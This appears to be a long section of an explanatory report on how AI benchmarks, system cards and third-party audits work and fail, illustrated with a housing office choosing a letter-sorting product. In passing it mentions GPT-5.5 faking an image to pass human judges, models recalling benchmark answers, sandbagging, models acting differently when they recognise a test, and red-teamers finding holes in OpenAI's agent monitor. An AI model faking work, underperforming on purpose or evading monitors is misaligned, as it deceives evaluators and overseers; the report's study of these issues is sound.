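SWE-bench shows how much work it takes to find such faults, even in a widely watched benchmark. The original version, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a programmer later resolved. The model is given the report or request, along with the code as it stood beforehand, and has to write its own solution. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is solved and the rest of the code still works.

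Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers per problem, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard figure in model releases.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests required details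 that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if the function had another name.

That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers did not review. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to get much above 84%, but the models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required an option from a later version of the software, which GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning.

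OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's ID.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, explains that the centre had also adopted Pro for its public dashboard because it was harder and covered several programming languages. Within eight months, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

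OpenAI then audited Pro as well, and describes the process in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same set and judged 249 broken. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

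If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so at least about 8 points of the top score of 80.3% came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count, it is at least about 14 points. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Defects can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and correcting for them requires going through the tasks.

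OpenAI has an interest here, since it sells models that these benchmarks rank. But the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice, and the first has some outside support. Without access to OpenAI's post, Wang and colleagues' agent flagged both of the faulty problems that OpenAI had described in detail. Coding benchmarks did relatively well in Wang and colleagues' audit, and most benchmarks in other fields have probably never had this much expert attention.

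### Contamination and optimisation towards the test

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It makes a score misleading because the model may reproduce a memorized answer that it could not have worked out. Truong and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones.

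Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on much of the public internet, which includes benchmarks and discussions of them. Testing can also cause it, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the company the questions, and the company could store them and train on them. The housing office's letters have never been published, so developers can't have collected them from the public internet. To reduce the risk from testing, the office should ask the vendor to commit not to keep the test data or train on it.

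A developer can also optimise towards a test without seeing its items. It can train on thousands of similar problems, or try several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. The model may get better at that sort of problem while improving much less at the wider task the test is meant to measure. This differs from choosing which results to publish, because it changes the score itself.

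Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI measurement is inherently unstable. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be judged, they work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. In AI, benchmark results bring attention and customers, so developers organise their work around them. A better benchmark helps for a while, but developers then work towards that one too. Gasser and colleagues conclude that all metrics decay under enough pressure and that oversight bodies should plan for it. They recommend that each major test have an expiry date unless someone shows that it still works, and that regulators look for warning signs such as a sudden run of near-perfect scores, or gains on the test without matching gains in real use.

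Much of this is persuasive, and an expiry date would have been useful for SWE-bench Verified, but pressure explains only part of what went wrong with that benchmark. Its faulty tests were there from the start and would have rejected correct fixes even if no developer had cared about the score. Gasser and colleagues also write as if a model adapts to its evaluations with no human in between. But a model learns from a benchmark only if the developer's training includes it or something like it, and a careful developer can keep such material out.

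The argument applies most strongly to a famous public benchmark used to decide who leads the industry. No developer will tune a model to one city's 500 unpublished letters, although a vendor might if forty cities adopted the same set. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make scores less reliable even without contamination.

### Hidden tests, new items and real work

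One response to contamination is to keep the test items secret. NIST has done this for years in its tests of face recognition software, and in July 2026 it launched a similar programme for AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations give NIST a suitable dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. A large housing authority could in principle submit its own letters and find out how leading models handle them without running a test itself.

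The programme is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, each with between 641 and 10,000 trials and all using images: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variations in human genomes, and recognising public emergencies. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, but AITE opened with results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks.

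Hidden tests normally require either the evaluator to trust the developer with its questions or the developer to trust the evaluator with its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this that Google DeepMind tried in August with Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot read the questions and the evaluator cannot copy the model. Evaluators no longer depend on a promise not to read the questions, but they still have to trust the environment's design, because it is one of Google's own cloud products.

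Secrecy also has drawbacks. A hidden test can measure the wrong thing as easily as a public one, and outsiders are less likely to notice. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because those 731 tasks were public. Truong and colleagues also worry about companies that run private benchmarks while selling services to the developers they rank. They suggest keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. That seems sensible, but an independent reviewer would still need to check the test items for defects.

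Another response is to keep replacing the items. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, adds new problems continuously, and some tests generate fresh questions from templates. A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist during its training. But new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so changes in the score from year to year are hard to interpret. Somebody also has to check every new batch for faults.

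Hiding or renewing a test's items doesn't make it more like real work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tries to come closer to real work by using 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent over 6,000 hours on these projects, and their work was worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare what it produces with what the professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

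When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 41.3% at high effort in November, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error for a score of 41.3% on 240 projects is about 6 points, so the rise is far too big to be chance. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work.

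Human judging makes the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this automated judge until it matched the human scores for older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was badly malformed. The automated judge still ranked the models in almost the same order as the humans did.

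Even the human scores support only a limited claim. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar ones for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer's job also includes finding clients, working out what they want and adapting when they change their minds. So a score of 41.3% on the index does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelancers' jobs.

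### Uses that survive these problems

A flawed benchmark can still detect regressions, where a new version of a system does worse than the old one. The housing office can run its 500 letters again whenever the vendor changes the product. Most of the test's faults affect both runs equally, because a wrongly labelled letter counts against both versions and an unrepresentative mix of letters is the same mix each time. If the score falls from 92% to 85%, something has probably gone wrong, even if the test is a poor measure of good service. An old benchmark on which every model scores 98% is useless for choosing between them but can still detect a regression.

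A steady score is weaker evidence, because the new version may have become worse at letters that the test does not include, or its training data may include the test letters. The office should add some recent letters each time and report their results separately, so that scores on the original 500 remain comparable.

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. A product that misfiles a third of simple, correctly labelled letters is not ready for use, and the office can reject it without knowing how a better product would perform in practice. Low scores can also help the office cut a long list of vendors to two or three, which it can then try on live mail with staff checking the results. Before rejecting a product, someone should read a sample of its errors, since the SWE-bench audits found that many apparent failures were correct answers.

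Benchmarks also remain useful to developers as an inexpensive guide during training. But once a developer has used a test to decide how to train a model, the score on that test is no longer independent evidence about the finished product. Purchasers should ask for results on test items the developer did not use to make those decisions.

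## How test results are reported, and what reports leave out

When the housing office tests a letter sorter, the software logs every letter, the prompt, the model's answer, the correct label and the settings of the run. Several people then shorten this record, so the manager who signs the contract usually sees only one number.

Suppose the log shows that the product misfiled 40 of the 500 letters, and that 15 of those 40 were about urgent repairs. The score of 92% doesn't separate those 15 from the other errors. The vendor's report may give the 92% without the prompt or the number of attempts. A leaderboard keeps the score, adds a rank and drops most of the test conditions that the vendor reported. A dashboard averages the score with results from other tests, and a letter grade turns the average into an A. Every step can be accurate, but the manager can't tell from the A that the product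 misfiled 15 letters about urgent repairs.

### Reading a system card

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5. The card's executive summary, the part a busy manager is most likely to read, is fairly candid.

Some of the reported test conditions are clear. Anthropic tested how the model behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. To test how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. Like the tests on Mythos 5.1, these tests are suited to finding dangers, but they don't show how often the product customers buy will misbehave.

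The summary is vaguer about uncertainty. Results on election integrity were slightly lower than for the previous model, Opus 5, but "within the margin of error". That sentence gives neither the scores nor the margin. The model also gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly on illegal substances. The summary mentions no margin of error for this result, so a reader can't tell whether the model got worse or the difference was due to chance.

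Anthropic does report negative results. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. As an agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A security company would need the actual rates to weigh the additional help against the fewer refusals.

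Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the company's own researchers, and external testing supported that conclusion. The sentence reporting that testing does not name the tester or describe the test.

In a remark about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Anthropic also says it has temporarily set its safeguards more cautiously while it works on reducing false alarms. This matters to businesses that do legitimate security work, because the product will block some harmless requests. To find out how many, customers would need to look in the body of the card or ask the company.

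A test's format can hide a difference between models even when the developer discloses the format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which the models had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which makes the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

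Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's best performance, or a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

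### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies each year on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
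| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test items | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties it hired to assess risk | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and some became stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance, had published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer did so. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so perhaps customers who ask for this information tend to get it.

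Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench, but few report much on "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover qualities such as fairness and safety. According to AI News, most entries in the report's table of responsible AI results are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks.

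An empty entry doesn't mean that the developer skipped safety testing. Much of what Anthropic reports in its Opus 5.5 card comes from internal tests, which would leave its entries in such a table blank. But a purchaser can't compare one company's internal tests with another's. Shared benchmarks don't fully solve this. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined the documents that came with a week of major releases and found that developers may use different versions, tools or settings for the same benchmark.

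The largest body of evidence is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks into one database. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. The database draws on leaderboards and converted test records, so it may miss settings that a developer states only in a long document.

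For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these gaps are probably due to chance. And although about half of these groups showed such a gap, only 7.2% of all the pairings with more than one reporting party did. A purchaser who finds a single published score should still treat it as one organisation's measurement.

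### Choosing the best of many scores

A developer can also improve a published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

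Reporting only the best of several versions' scores raises the reported score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a vendor builds 27 versions of a letter sorter, each of which would sort 85% of letters correctly in the long run. It tests each version on a separate sample of 500 letters, so every score has a standard error of 1.6 points. Some versions happen to get easier letters than others. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 2.0 standard errors, or 3.2 points, above the true value, and the vendor can advertise about 88.2%. The expected gain would be 0.9 points with two versions and 2.5 with ten.

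The usual margin of error does not account for this. A purchaser who calculated it from the published score would get 88.2%, give or take 2.8 points, a range that excludes the true figure of 85%. The gain is smaller if all the versions sort the same letters, because an easy sample then raises all their scores. Testing the winning version again on new letters removes the gain, since that version would average 85% on them. Purchasers should ask for a score on fresh items and ask how many versions the vendor tested.

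Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margins of error, so it was probably luck. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and picking the better version is ordinary product development, but readers see the winner's rating without learning how many versions were tested. The researchers want the site to publish every score and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but picking the highest of many noisy scores gives a company an advantage whatever their data show.

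*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A purchaser who read those scores together would have seen a combination of strengths that no single model necessarily had.

It is unclear how much such practices distort scores across the industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers report results on and ten that they don't. Models should look better on the first group if developers tune for those benchmarks or report results selectively, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and an industry average can't rule out distortion by one company on one leaderboard.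 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every published score is heavily inflated.

### One name for several measures

A score can also mislead because its name has more than one meaning. Suppose a product has to flag letters about urgent repairs, and 50 of an office's 500 letters are urgent. It flags 60 letters, 40 of them correctly. It handles 470 of the 500 letters correctly, so its accuracy is 94%.

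Many benchmarks report F1 instead. F1 averages the share of flagged letters that were urgent (40 of 60) and the share of urgent letters that the product flagged (40 of 50). It uses the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be, and here it comes to 73%. The vendor could also calculate F1 for the letters that weren't urgent, which gives 97%, or average the two F1 scores to get a "macro F1" of 85%. All these figures are correct, and they all describe the same test, in which the product failed to flag ten urgent letters.

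*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found the same names used for different measures. In SimpleQA, "accuracy" is the share of short factual answers that are right, but in RuLES it is the share of cases in which the model obeys explicit rules. "F1" is a macro F1 in GuardEval, while MiniCheck calculates it over individual claims. A "safety score" can measure whether a model kept information secret, or it can be a weighted measure of medical safety. A high refusal rate is good when the requests are harmful but bad in OR-Bench, which counts refusals of safe requests.

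Solanke did not count how often such clashes occur. A purchaser can avoid most of the confusion by asking for the counts behind the score. For the housing office, these would be the number of urgent letters the product flagged, the number it missed and the number of false alarms.

### Averages, worst cases and letter grades

Dashboards combine many such measures into one result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models on four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and presents each item to a model in several altered forms, including one set in an invented workplace scenario. Visitors to the dashboard can adjust how it combines the results and see how the grades change.

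One setting determines whether a score reports the average or the worst case. Suppose two models are tested on ten harmful requests, each in five versions. Model A refuses every version of eight requests and complies with every version of the other two. Model B refuses four versions of every request and complies with the fifth. Both refuse 40 times out of 50, so both average 80%. The worst-case score counts only a model's worst response to each request, so model A still scores 80% but model B scores zero.

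The average score is more useful for estimating how often ordinary use will go wrong, while the worst-case score matters more when someone may keep rewording a request until it works. Worst-case scores tend to fall as testers try more wordings, so they are comparable only if the testers put in equal effort.

All 18 models scored lower in the worst-case setting, by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 49. On the index's grading scale, both averages would get a B, while the worst-case scores would get a D+ for Llama and a C for Qwen. Some of the drop may come from the rewording itself. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered requests still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

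Another setting controls how much a model's general capability counts against it, on the view that a more capable model can do more damage. The formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a capability score from another index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the visitor chooses. Take one model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20. At w = 0 they score 80 and 60. At w = 0.5 they score √(80 × 40), or about 57, and √(60 × 80), or about 69, so the less safe model now leads. A regulator worried about disasters may have good reason to use such a weight. A housing office that did so would be marking a product down for the very ability it wants to buy.

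Letter grades discard more information. In one view of the dashboard, Anthropic scores 73.5 overall, which is a B+, and 73.3 on cyber offence, which is a B. OpenAI's overall score of 67.5 is also a B. A difference of 0.2 points changes the letter, while one of nearly 6 points doesn't. Broad category names can also hide how little evidence supports a grade. The grade for "loss of control" rests on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or survival. A good grade shows that a model gives reassuring answers, which is weak evidence about what it would do.

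Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored the dashboard. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small, and because the answers are self-reported, actual understanding may have been worse. Visitors to this dashboard can at least open each grade and see the benchmarks behind it, but a manager with a printed grade can't.

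### What a usable report must state

A deployer needs far less than the full log, but a report must include at least six things before anyone can apply its results to a real job.

| Item | What to state | Example for the letter sorter |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Exact product and model versions, and the test dates | Version 4.2, with the base model's version number; June 10–12 |
| Configuration | Instructions, tools, safeguards, human checks and number of attempts | Standard prompt, access to the mailbox, no human check, one attempt per letter |
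| Task population | The real work that the items represent, and how the tester chose them | 500 letters drawn at random from all those the office received last year |
| Failure definition | What counts as a failure, with serious failures counted separately | Any letter in the wrong queue; urgent repairs listed separately |
| Uncertainty | Counts, margins of error, and the number of runs and versions tried | 40 of 500 misfiled (8%, give or take 2.4 points); 15 of 50 urgent repairs misfiled (30%, give or take 13 points); one version tried |
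| Known untested uses | Foreseeable uses that the test did not cover | Handwritten letters and letters in other languages |

The manager would learn from this page that a product that scored 92% misfiled nearly a third of the letters about urgent repairs. The wide margin of error on that figure would also show that the office needs to test the product on more of these letters before relying on it.

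Usually, no single company can fill in the whole table. The developer of a base model knows its version and test settings but can't describe the letters that a particular city receives. The vendor or the housing office has to supply the task population and decide which failures matter. Even a thorough system card from the developer can therefore leave much of the table for the deployer to fill in.

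Developers sometimes have good reasons to hold details back. Publishing test items can contaminate a benchmark, and the details of a weapons-related test may be dangerous. Neither concern justifies leaving out the version number or the margin of error. Reed and colleagues suggest that one sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary, would show readers what a private test involves without exposing the whole test. The STREAM standard accepts a third party's confirmation in place of sensitive details.

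A report should also state when its results stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Vendors could do the same with test results, so that the 92% would expire when they changed the model or its configuration. Customers would then need to know which version they were using. At least six of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed no protocol for versioning their models, so their customers may struggle to tell whether a report still describes the product they have.

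## How a third-party audit works and what assurance it gives

Suppose the housing office won't sign a contract until an outside auditor has checked the vendor's claim that its letter sorter files 92% of letters correctly. The assurance the office gets from the audit depends on what the auditor agreed to examine, what the vendor let the auditor see, and what both allowed into the published report.

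### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the vendor first agree on a scope, which could be one version of the letter sorter or the vendor's whole process for testing and releasing software. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Their approach covers the whole company, including its computing hardware. A narrower scope can lead to what they call an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. For example, a company may guard its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

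The auditor then needs criteria, the standards for judging the facts. The vendor's 92% is one possible criterion. The office might add that at least 95% of urgent repairs must reach the right queue. An auditor can apply criteria only if they are this specific, and in frontier AI they often aren't. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should for now focus on producing evidence about that risk.

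The auditor then negotiates access to the product, the test logs and the staff. To protect trade secrets, auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already provide.

Once access is settled, the auditor gathers evidence and tests the claim. For the letter sorter, the auditor could rerun the 500 letters, check a sample of the staff's labels, and compare the version number in the logs with the version on sale. A signed statement from the vendor's chief engineer is also evidence, but weaker, because the auditor has only the engineer's word for it.

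The company should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but it could also use that chance to soften the verdict. To guard against this, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, listed the differences in an appendix and recommended the original version to readers. Terms are sometimes less favourable to the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

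A good auditor reports separately on whether a claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. In the May review, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's agreement helps readers judge the risk from Opus 4.6, but its criticism is more useful for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next survey.

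The published report should then state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

With public access, the auditor uses the product as any customer could and reads what the vendor has published. The auditor can find failures this way, since a single gas leak report filed under "rent" shows the product can make that mistake. But the auditor can't learn how the vendor arrived at 92%, or whether it held back a worse result.

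With privileged query access, the auditor still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but can test several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and read the model's written reasoning. The auditor can then distinguish what the model is able to do from what the filters block. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails, to see how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed. Low scores are still hard to interpret, because a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

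Access to internals means access to the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Auditors can use these to look for signs of sandbagging, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They can also compute a statistical signature for the model and check that customers are using the same model. For the housing office, that check would show whether the 92% was measured on the product it is about to buy.

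None of this shows how people at the company behaved. For that, the auditor needs to interview staff and read release checklists, incident reports, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power. These can show whether managers released a product before the safety team had finished, or how many versions the company tried before it advertised the best score. Interviews are useful because a company's practice often differs from its written policy.

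### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, so readers know how much confidence to place in a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written reasoning; some internal information; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming (trying to make the system misbehave); document review; a few interviews | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
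| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging; matching the audited model to the deployed one; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026, given better protection of trade secrets and standard methods |
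| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | Continuous automated monitoring; research into how the models work inside; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice visits to facilities | Several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; hardware tests; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with large investments |

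The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the level of the audit. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A housing office won't pay that much to check a letter sorter, so it will depend on someone else's audit of the base model. From the level of that audit, the office could tell how much checking the auditor did before reaching a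 verdict.

### Why the lower levels are weak against deception

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample resemble the rest.

Suppose the letter-sorter vendor has records of 100 past tests and carelessly leaves five that went badly out of its report. If the vendor hands over all 100 records and the auditor reads 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 68%. Reading 50 raises it to 97%. But if the vendor deletes the five before handing over the rest, the auditor cannot find them even by reading every remaining record.

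The auditor needs evidence that the vendor doesn't control to discover the deletion, such as a cloud provider's bill for 100 test runs or an employee who remembers the missing ones. The higher levels add evidence of this kind. Auditors would account for the company's computing power to check for undisclosed training runs, and would rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification and is meant to withstand a company that cheats with great skill and resources.

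No such audit has taken place. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first at AAL-1. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, but METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

Even a lower-level audit, such as one at AAL-2, can expose cherry-picked results, sloppy testing and staff who ignore the company's policy, all of which can happen without a cover-up. Many problems with published scores are of this kind.

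### Practice in December 2025, and what has changed

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got early or privileged access, but seldom to a model's internals. Evaluators generally worked under one-off confidential contracts, and some system cards didn't name them. Assessments concentrated on what models could do or tended to do, and rarely covered safeguards or a company's safety culture. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part.

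Access has since improved at the leading companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

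Evaluators have also begun to test companies' safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the deployed system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

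Access terms still vary, even between reviews of the same company. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but they had started it under the old terms and based it on a single internal document. Readers who are told only that METR reviewed something therefore learn little about how much METR saw.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

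The most detailed recent example concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also said it was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured further improvement. The speed matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold meant to give early warning of a dramatic acceleration.

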